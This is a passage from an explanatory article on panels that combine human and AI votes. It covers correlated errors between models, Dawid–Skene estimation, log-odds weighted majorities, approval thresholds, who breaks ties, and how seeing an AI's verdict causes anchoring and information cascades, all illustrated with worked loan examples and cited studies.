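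At an accuracy of 80%, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842. Dividing by √0.6, or 0.775, gives 1.087, and Φ(−1.087) is 13.9%. So if each member is wrong 20% of the time, a panel of unlimited size will still be wrong about 14% of the time. A panel of three is wrong 17% of the time, so it achieves half of the possible improvement. Across the middle 90% of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between families, the error of an unlimited panel ranges from about 4% to 18%.

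The formula assumes identical members, but real panels also gained little from size. When Li and Hai enlarged mixed panels from 3 models to 25, the loss fell by 21% in fact-checking, 13% in code review and 11% in the misconceptions task. In maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing, the loss rose by 3%.

*Nine Judges* converts the same limit into a number of effective votes, *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], where *n* is the number of members and *r* is their average ordinary correlation. At a correlation of 0.39, that gives the 2.2 votes reported earlier for nine judges, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

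A large panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

### Do humans and AI make different mistakes?

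A human and an AI also share errors, though usually fewer than two AIs do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and AI forecasts of world events and the results of social science experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three AI models with one another.

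| Source | Task | Between AI models | Between humans and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Safety-related judgments | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Tan and colleagues | Real or fake photographs | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Byun and Wilder | Forecasts of events | not measured | 0.96 |
| Byun and Wilder | Results of experiments | not measured | 0.22 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts of events | 0.77 | not measured |

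In the forecasting figures, unlike the first two rows, an error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Two people who answer 50% to every question would therefore have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any particular mistake. This may account for some of the 0.96. Among human forecasters, though, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the correlation is usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

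All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fake photographs. Four models with the same average ability but independent errors would all have missed only about 10%. On 18.8% of all the photographs, most of the human viewers were right and most of the models were wrong. On another 15.2%, both majorities were wrong.

Shi and colleagues estimated how much a panel could gain from such differences. A perfect referee, who picked the right answer whenever either source had it, would have been right on 78% to 79% of items when choosing between humans and one AI, and on 75% when choosing between two AIs. But none of the automatic methods they tried did better, on average, than the more accurate source alone.

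Telling an AI to think differently from people has had mixed results. When Byun and Wilder prompted models to take a contrarian view, the correlation with human forecasts of events fell from 0.96 to 0.50. But only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task they tried turned a positive correlation negative. Under their theory, a negative correlation guarantees a gain from using the AI even if its exact skill is unknown, as long as its forecasts are at least somewhat informative. A positive correlation guarantees a gain only if it is small enough, and the better the human is, the smaller it must be.

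If a panel's human members will vote without AI help, the panel should measure their errors without it too. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided humans were right on 36.7% of the items that one AI got wrong. With suggestions from the same AI, they were right on only 20.6% of those items.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the panel tests its AI on 100 past cases and the AI gets 90 right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the AI's true accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%.

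That range affects the weights the panel should set. If errors are independent, the best weight for a member with accuracy *p* is proportional to ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. An AI that is right 90% of the time should count twice as much as a human who is right 75% of the time. At the ends of the interval, it should count 1.5 or 2.9 times as much. With three humans, this difference doesn't change the panel's decisions, because at any weight between 1 and 3 the AI needs one human on its side to win. With four humans, the AI and one human would lose to the other three at a weight of 1.5 but beat them at 2.9.

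The separate error rates are harder to measure precisely. If only 10 of the 100 cases are bad and the AI approves one of them, its measured false approval rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40%. Measuring a 10% rate to within 3 points takes about 400 bad cases. When one application in ten is bad, finding that many takes about 4,000 ordinary applications, so it makes sense to include extra bad cases in the test.

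Estimating correlations between members' errors takes even more data. On 100 bad cases, an AI that wrongly approves 10 and a human who wrongly approves 25 would share two or three mistakes by chance. If they share six, the estimated correlation is 0.27, but that figure depends on only three or four shared mistakes beyond those expected by chance.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many panels learn the outcomes only of cases they approved. Suppose the AI in the worked example decides alone on the 1,000 loan applications, of which 100 are bad, and gets 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones wrong. It approves 820, and 10 of those borrowers default. The bank sees that 98.8% of its loans were repaid, but it can't work out either error rate, because both depend on how many of the 180 rejected applicants would have repaid. If all 180 would have defaulted, the AI wrongly approved 5% of bad applications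 and made no false rejections. If all 180 would have repaid, it approved every bad application and rejected 18% of the good ones.

The bank could approve a random tenth of the 180 applications that the AI rejects. About nine of those 18 loans would be repaid, which suggests that about 90 of the rejected applicants were good. The other nine or so would default, and 18 loans give only a rough estimate. A panel that certifies buildings can't run this experiment, but it can send a random sample of rejected cases for a much more thorough inspection.

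A bank's archive of approved loans contains only applications that convinced its human staff. If the same applications tend to convince a new AI, testing it on that archive will overstate its false approval rate and understate its false rejection rate, because it will approve more of the bad loans and reject fewer of the good ones than it would among all applicants.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

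*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that treating a strong AI's answers as the truth when no outcomes are available makes weaker models look better than they are, because the strong AI marks their mistakes as correct whenever it makes the same ones.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that needs no answer key. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as the provisional truth.
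2. Estimate each member's error rates by comparing their verdicts with it.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is good, giving more weight to members who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method assumes that members err independently given the correct answer to a case, and that each member's error rates stay the same from case to case. It also has to assume that members are mostly better than chance, because if every member's accuracy flipped, for example from 90% to 10%, they would agree just as often.

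A simple case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. If two members are equally accurate on good and bad cases and err independently, and *a* is how often they agree, then

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

On the worked panel, the AI agrees with each human 70% of the time, and two humans agree with each other 62.5% of the time. For one AI and two humans, these rates give three equations in three unknown accuracies. The only solution in which every member does better than chance is 90% accuracy for the AI and 75% for each human.

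If a second AI that is also right 90% of the time replaces one human, and the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.6, as the models' errors did in the study by Shi and colleagues, the AIs agree 92.8% of the time instead of the 82% expected from independent errors. The same equations then give an estimated accuracy of 96% for each AI and 72% for the human. The calculation counts the AIs' shared mistakes as evidence that they are accurate, and it lowers the human's estimate for disagreeing with them.

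Gorbett and colleagues point out that methods of this kind usually assume independent errors and fail when models share errors. In *Nine Judges*, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote, although it slightly beat the majority vote in another. With only three members, the votes can't show whether errors are independent. If each member has separate false approval and false rejection rates, the method must estimate seven numbers (two for each member and the share of bad cases), which uses up all seven independent frequencies that three yes-or-no votes supply.

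Gorbett and colleagues propose a check on shared errors that doesn't assume AIs make mistakes independently. They ask two AIs about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both AIs accept both statements, they must share a mistake, so the frequency of such cases sets a minimum for their shared errors. A bank could likewise ask whether an applicant will repay and, separately, whether the applicant will default. But the check can't detect a mistake when both AIs consistently give the same wrong answer. Only a case with a known outcome can expose it.

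## Setting the weights and the approval threshold

Once a panel has measured its members' error rates, it can work out how much weight each vote should have and how much support an approval should need. The calculation is easiest in odds. In the worked example, the odds are 3 to 1 that a human member is right and 9 to 1 that the AI is.

### Weights from odds

If good and bad cases are equally common, the odds that a case is good start at 1 to 1. When members err independently, each approval multiplies those odds by that member's odds of being right, and each rejection divides them by the same number. If all three humans approve a case and the AI rejects it, the odds that it is good are 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 9, or 3 to 1, so the panel should approve it. If the AI and one human approve and the other two humans reject, the odds are 9 × 3 ÷ (3 × 3), which is also 3 to 1.

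Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which is why each member's vote has the weight given earlier, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], the logarithm of their odds of being right. Under this rule, called a weighted majority, the side with more total weight wins.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) show that no other rule is right more often if errors are independent, the two options are equally likely to be correct, and the two kinds of error do equal harm.

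On the worked panel, each human has a weight of 1.10 and the AI has 2.20, so a vote is won either by the AI and at least one human or by all three humans. In 88.6% of cases, the AI is right and at least one human agrees with it. In another 4.2%, the AI is wrong and all three humans are right. The panel is therefore right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone, so it shows complementarity. The whole gain comes from cases where the humans unanimously overrule the AI, which they do correctly in 4.2% of cases and wrongly in 1.4%.

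That gain disappears quickly if the humans share mistakes. Suppose a common cause, such as a misleading document, determines all three human verdicts in 16% of cases, and the humans judge independently in the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.16. A unanimous human vote against the AI is right no more than half the time, even if the AI's errors are still independent of the humans' errors, and the panel is no more accurate than the AI alone.

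Shapley and Grofman suggest treating members who tend to make the same errors as a bloc. The bloc first reaches its own verdict, and the panel then weights that verdict by the accuracy of the bloc as a whole. Three runs of the same AI, which give nearly identical answers, would together get roughly the weight of one run.

### When a vote stops mattering

A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, but their power to change the outcome also depends on the other members' accuracy. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The 70% member outweighs the other two combined, so the most accurate rule is to let that person decide alone. If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, the most accurate rule becomes a simple majority.

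The AI on the worked panel would outweigh all three humans combined if its odds of being right exceeded 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is an accuracy of 96.4% (27/28). Above that accuracy, the humans' votes would never change a decision under the optimal rule, however carefully they read each case. With five humans instead of three, the AI would have to be right more than 99.6% of the time to outweigh them.

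At the other extreme, an AI that is less accurate than a single human should never affect the result, because two humans who agree always outweigh the third human and the AI. The best rule stays the same for any AI accuracy between 75% and 96.4%.

### Who should break ties

The panel can reach the same decisions without unequal votes if all four members have one vote each and the AI breaks ties. The AI still wins with at least one human on its side and loses when all three oppose it, so the panel is right 92.8% of the time, as with the weighted majority. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) also includes, among its weighted majority rules, a simple majority in which one member can break ties.

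Most committees would instead give the casting vote to a human chair. On the worked panel, this lowers accuracy to 87.2%, below the 88.6% that the panel would get by breaking ties with a coin toss. The AI is right in 75% of ties, and in those cases only one of the three humans is also right, who may not be the chair. Overall, the chair is right in only 42% of ties.

Giving the chair the casting vote may still be worthwhile, because the chair can explain a close decision to the people it affects and, unlike an AI, can be dismissed for getting it wrong. But on these numbers, a panel that does this makes 56 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than one that gives the casting vote to the AI.

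### Adding the costs of errors

Few panels face equally common cases and equally harmful errors. Nitzan and Paroush's theorem allows for both differences by moving the approval threshold and leaving the weights alone. The panel should approve a case when the odds from the members' votes exceed

required odds = (share of bad cases × cost of a false approval) ÷ (share of good cases × cost of a false rejection).

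Because the worked panel has only four members, the required odds lead to one of a handful of rules.

| Required odds | Approvals needed | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 243 | All four members | 0.2% | 62.0% |
| 3 to 27 | The AI and two humans | 1.6% | 24.1% |
| 1/3 to 3 | The AI and one human, or three humans | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 1/27 to 1/3 | The AI alone, or two humans | 24.1% | 1.6% |
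| 1/243 to 1/27 | Any one member | 62.0% | 0.2% |

Above 243, the panel should reject everything, and below 1/243 it should approve everything, because no combination of votes could justify doing otherwise.

For the 1,000 loan applications, of which 100 are bad, the required odds are 1.1 if a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. The weighted majority is still the best rule. It makes about 7 false approvals and 65 false rejections, for a total harm of 137 (counting each false rejection as 1), compared with 190 for the AI alone. If the two errors do equal harm, the required odds fall to 1/9, and the AI's approval is enough even when all three humans object. The panel then makes 38 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

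The theorem assumes that each member is equally accurate on good and bad cases. When a member's two error rates differ, their approvals and rejections should have different weights. An approval multiplies the odds that a case is good by the share of good cases the member approves, divided by the share of bad cases they approve. In the photograph test described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash accepted every real picture and 42% of the fakes, so its acceptance would multiply the odds that a picture is real by only 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4. Its rejection would prove that a picture is fake, if it really never rejects a real one.

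### How the AI gains a veto

Now suppose that good and bad cases are equally common and a false approval is four times as bad as a false rejection, so approval requires odds of at least 4 to 1 that the case is good. If the AI and two humans vote to approve and the third human votes to reject, the odds are 27 to 1. They are only 3 to 1 if the AI and just one human vote to approve, or if all three humans do and the AI votes to reject. Approval therefore needs the votes of the AI and at least two humans.

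This gives the AI a veto over approvals. If all three humans want to approve a case and the AI does not, the panel rejects it. No single human has a veto, because two of them must object to block a case that the AI approves. The humans have lost the final say on approvals, but they keep some control because the AI needs two of them to approve anything. The calculation does not depend on which members are human or who will have to answer for the decision.

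Restoring human authority makes the results only slightly worse here. In 1,000 such cases, the humans would unanimously approve about 28 that the AI rejects. Letting those approvals stand avoids 21 false rejections but adds 7 false approvals, which count four times as much, so the weighted error total rises from 152 to 159, or about 5%. The new rule is also easy to explain, because it gives every member one vote and requires three of the four to approve.

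The case for the veto also depends on a precise estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right less than 87.1% of the time, the three-out-of-four rule is better. If it is right more than 92.3% of the time, it should keep its veto and need only one human to approve a case. An AI that scores 90 out of 100 on a test could plausibly have a true accuracy below, between or above these two figures. A panel with only that evidence has little reason to let the AI overrule all its human members.

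### Testing the threshold

Li and Hai tested how much the choice of threshold matters on panels of three to nine language models with equal votes. They chose thresholds using half the cases and measured the results on the other half, for required odds from 1/4 to 4. They measured loss, in percentage points, as the false rejection rate plus the false approval rate multiplied by the required odds.

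A simple majority had an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold to minimize loss, as if errors were independent, reduced this to 52.5, and taking the measured correlations into account reduced it to 50.8. The first step produced 82% of the total reduction. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so the second-best threshold often seems to do almost as well as the best.

This result is encouraging for panels with little data. Choosing a threshold based on the harm that errors cause requires each member's two error rates, the share of bad cases and a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, while estimating correlations takes far more test cases. But Li and Hai's panels had no human members, and the test didn't compare different voting weights.

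Correlated errors matter more when a panel relies on unanimity to keep bad cases out. Li and Hai show that a unanimity rule approves more bad cases as members' errors become more correlated, so the 0.2% false approval rate in the table above is a best case.

### When combining beats the best member

Many AIs, and some humans, can give a probability instead of a yes or no, which lets a panel weight the same member differently from case to case. Franz Dietrich shows that a result like the log-odds rule holds when members report degrees of belief. An AI that gives its answer a 60% probability of being right would get a weight of 0.41 on that case, less than half of a human's 1.10. At 99%, its weight would be 4.6, more than the three humans' weights combined.

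This works when members' reports are independent, but calibrated probabilities alone don't guarantee a gain. A member is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases they give a 70% chance of being good turn out to be good. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a verdict will in some situations be less accurate than the panel's least accurate member, unless the rule practically always follows the same member.

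For example, suppose two calibrated members judge 100 loan applications, and each gives the higher estimate in half of the disputed cases.

| Members' estimates of the chance of repayment | Applications | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 90% | 45 | 45 |
| One says 90%, the other says 30% | 10 | 0 |
| Both say 30% | 45 | 15 |

Each member alone would be right on 80 applications. If the panel averages their estimates, it approves the ten disputed applications at 60% and is right on only 75. A panel that had kept records would know that disputed applicants default, so it could reject them and be right on 85.

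Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that allow combinations to succeed, independence and data on how members' predictions and the outcomes occur together. Under an exception to their theorem, the panel can also safely follow a calibrated member who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. One member could therefore make all the decisions while another corrects only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the member may be wrong much more than 5% of the time when the others disagree.

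*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a condition that a panel can check against its records. It considers a human and an AI whose shared answer stands when they agree. The combination is more accurate than either member alone exactly when decisions that side with the less accurate member against the other, whether that is the human or the AI, are right more often than wrong.

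The same test applies to the panel in the worked example if its humans are treated as one side. Under the weighted majority, the humans overrule the AI only when all three disagree with it, and they are then right 75% of the time. With a human chair breaking ties, they overrule it more often but are right only 42% of the time, so the panel does worse than the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical judgments. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table shows how often clinicians were right when they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

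| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Clinician right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
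| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in only the last three tasks, where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

The counts from the four failures suggest instead that clinicians were mostly too reluctant to follow the AI. Clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, but those who had been wrong when the AI was right adopted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. A more accurate AI also makes the condition harder to meet, because there are more cases in which only the AI is right.

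The spinal X-ray results also show that following a shared answer isn't essential to improving accuracy. Clinicians sometimes abandoned a diagnosis that they and the AI had both reached, and this did more harm than good. But they corrected so many individual errors that the final decisions were still about 9 points more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. This was the smallest of the seven datasets, with 288 judgments.

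*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found similar difficulties in a larger review, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, humans with AI did 0.64 better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the humans when the humans alone were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

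One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

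In more than 95% of the systems in that review, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. The review is therefore strong evidence about advice but provides little evidence about voting rules. A weighted majority relies on members making different mistakes, not on anyone's ability to recognise good advice.

Better AI doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. Combinations did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies varied in too many ways to show that dividing the work was the cause. The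 agents' analysis may also contain errors, since the researchers checked only small samples of it.

Talking with an AI may help people in cases where one-way advice from it does not. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. People who talked with GPT-4o did better than either, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. In separate experiments with one-way advice, people with AI did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model, and people may have less to add to a stronger one.

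### Equal votes when data are few

To calculate the optimal weights, a panel needs to know how accurate its members are. If it estimates this from a short test, the log-odds formula can produce very inaccurate weights, because it gives infinite weight to anyone with a perfect score. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten cases right in a ten-case test. A panel that used the formula would then let that AI make every decision alone.

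Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a correction for this. In its simplest form, the panel adds one right answer and one wrong answer to each member's record before calculating the weights. A member who got *k* of *m* cases right has

weight = ln[(*k* + 1) / (*m* − *k* + 1)].

An AI that scored ten out of ten then has a weight of ln 11, or about 2.4. Humans who scored eight out of ten each have a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, so three of them together can still outvote the AI.

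Berend and Kontorovich compared several rules in simulated panels of five, and the corrected weights did best. The uncorrected log-odds weights needed about 60 test cases per member, on average, to outperform a cruder rule that weighted members by how far their measured accuracy exceeded 50%.

Equal votes did worst, with an accuracy of 50%, but the simulation put them at a disadvantage. It drew members' accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so about half of the members did worse than chance, and few real panels would knowingly appoint such members. Unlike equal voting, a weighted rule can count their votes in reverse.

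Equal votes make more sense when every member is probably competent but nobody knows who is best. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) defends a simple majority for even-sized committees whose members' accuracies are not common knowledge. Shapley and Grofman note that a simple majority may be close to optimal in a large group, where no single vote matters much.

On a small panel, equal votes can noticeably reduce accuracy if one member is much better than the others. The worked panel is right 92.8% of the time when the AI breaks ties and 88.6% when a coin toss does. But if the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, the panel would be right 75.9% of the time with the AI breaking ties and 80.2% with a coin toss. Using equal votes and a coin toss therefore protects the panel against an AI that is much worse than expected. It lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points if the AI is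 as good as expected and raises it by about the same amount if the AI's accuracy is only 60%.

The two arrangements are equally accurate when the AI is right 75% of the time, like each human. To choose between them, the panel only has to find out whether the AI is more accurate than one of its human members, but even that requires enough test cases. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 75%. With 20 cases each, the measured gap has a standard error of about 12 points, nearly as large as the true gap of 15 points. With 100 cases each, the standard error is about 5 points.

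Small panels rarely need weights more precise than this. *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts* (Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush) considers panels of up to five people choosing between two options that are equally likely to be right and equally harmful if wrong. The best rule is always one of seven weighted majority rules, however accurate the members are. A new panel could start with equal votes and let the AI break ties once its record is clearly better than a human's.

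A panel that learns the outcome of every decision can also adjust its weights after each one. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) do this for groups of language models by scoring each model's answers. They note that the log-odds weights are known to be optimal only for choices between two options. Their method also needs a score for every answer, which a lender doesn't have for the applicants it rejects.

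## When the panel should see the AI's verdict, and how it should discuss it

The best weights for a panel's votes assume that members err independently. They are unlikely to do so if the humans know the AI's verdict when they vote, so the panel has to choose the order in which members judge a case and reveal their verdicts. There are three basic sequences:

- AI first: the humans see the AI's verdict before they judge the case.
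- Humans first: each human records a verdict, then sees the AI's and may revise their own.
- Sealed votes: every member, including the AI, judges alone, and the decision rule combines the verdicts.

### Information cascades

When people decide one after another, they can have good reason to ignore their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has private evidence and can see only what earlier people chose. Ann follows her evidence. Bob does the same if his evidence agrees with Ann's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her own evidence points the other way, because Ann's evidence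 was favourable and Bob's probably was. Everyone after Carol faces the same choice, so later decisions reveal no more private evidence.

Suppose the three humans on the panel in the worked example are each right 75% of the time. Their majority is right 84.4% of the time if they vote in secret, but 79.7% if they vote aloud in turn.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI verdict that everyone sees before judging. If the AI is at least as accurate as each person, the first person should follow it whatever her own evidence suggests, and so should everyone after her. On the worked panel, the AI's verdict counts for twice as much as a human's, so no human's evidence alone is enough to justify opposing it. All three humans copy the AI, and the panel is right 90% of the time, compared with 92.8% when votes are sealed and the AI breaks ties. An outsider might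 mistake the four matching verdicts for independent opinions.

A more accurate AI starts fewer cascades in the wrong direction, but people are also less likely to correct the mistakes it still makes.

Real people follow AI less consistently than this. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true, helped by an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average person gave the AI's verdict less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. Most participants never followed the AI on its verdict alone, but a minority relied on it enough to start a cascade.

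A more realistic estimate for the worked panel uses the rates at which people took and resisted advice in the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed. The table assumes each human reacts to the AI at these rates, independently of the others. The AI gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong.

| Sequence | Panel right | AI mistakes the panel corrects | Correct AI verdicts the panel overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
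| Sealed votes, AI breaks ties | 92.8% | 42 | 14 |
| Humans revise after seeing the AI's verdict, AI votes and breaks ties | 91.8% | 22 | 4 |
| Humans revise after seeing the AI's verdict, only humans vote | 89.9% | 65 | 65 |
| AI first, every human copies it | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the AI influences the result twice, through its own vote and through the humans it has persuaded. The humans then correct about half as many of its mistakes as they do with sealed votes.

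### Anchoring

A verdict can also influence people who haven't thought about how accurate its source is, through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images, alone and with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 and their own earlier estimate 0.57. Under time pressure, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. Giving weight to a good estimate is sensible for someone working alone, but when panel members do this and the AI also votes, the panel counts the AI's view more than once.

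Seeing an AI's answer also makes people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants declined to give a judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, participants with advice still declined only 7% of the time. A panel that wants to know which cases its members find hard should therefore ask them before showing them the AI's verdict. Members who expect to see that verdict may also put less effort into their own.

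Anchoring also matters on value questions, where accuracy can't justify the AI's influence. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that bare AI verdicts had little effect on people's moral choices, but that people conformed to verdicts with reasons about as much as they did to a human majority. If a lending panel has to decide how many good borrowers to turn away to stop one bad loan, its human members should settle that before they read an AI's argument.

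Explaining an AI's advice doesn't always help people see when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of breaking down and explaining the advice of an AI that was right 75% of the time. These methods changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 explained how each fact about a case might have led to an AI's recommendation. Showing these explanations one by one or all at once didn't significantly improve decisions. Accuracy did improve when software chose a few explanations to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them.

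### Experiments that change the order

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products from Amazon. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. The first source anchored their opinions. Reviews could shift an opinion that the AI summary had formed, but the summary had less influence when it came second. These ratings have no ground truth, so the experiment measured influence, not accuracy. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so asking panel members afterwards whether the AI influenced them is a poor substitute for recording what they thought before they saw its verdict.

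A trial that measured the quality of doctors' decisions didn't favour putting the humans first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own assessment of a case. Clinicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by a statistically significant 8.9 percentage points.

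The AI scored 87% on its own, so a procedure that led clinicians to follow it more often would tend to raise their scores. The result might be different with an AI less accurate than the clinicians. Each clinician also decided alone, so there were no other members whose independent verdicts the AI could have influenced.

The trial also showed that an AI can anchor on humans' answers. Clinicians in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, although the system was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A panel with sealed votes should therefore hide the humans' verdicts from the AI as well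 as the AI's verdict from the humans.

Neither experiment tested sealed votes. The best evidence on them comes from the hybrid confirmation tree, which hides the AI's verdict from both humans. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found the tree more accurate than AI advice to a single human by an average of 4.45 percentage points. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, the tree's advantage was 8 points when the first reader was among the least accurate judges and 1.9 points when the first reader was among the most accurate. Advising a single human is simpler, but a panel that already has several people reading each case gains more by keeping their verdicts separate.

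### Advice from several AIs

Some panels may consult several AIs, which can put pressure on a human much as a group of colleagues would. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with 348 people in Japan. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone and were right 64% of the time. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on 70% of the cases, and gave a final answer.

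Three advisers were better than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy.

The level of agreement among the AI advisers had a large effect on whether people changed their answers. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of five AIs switched to the majority's answer.

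| Split among the five AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. People's answers still improved after a 4–1 split in all three tasks, but not after a 3–2 split, which also lowered their confidence.

Unanimous AIs were persuasive even when they were wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong one, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. A panel that consults several AIs should therefore show any dissent among them, not only the majority's answer.

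Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the poor results after 3–2 splits to confusion, but participants also had less to gain from following a 3–2 majority. If the AIs' errors were independent, such a majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one AI. Each participant faced the panel of AIs alone, so the experiment can't show whether a human colleague's dissent would protect a group in the same way, or how people influence one another during discussion.

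### What a split vote reveals

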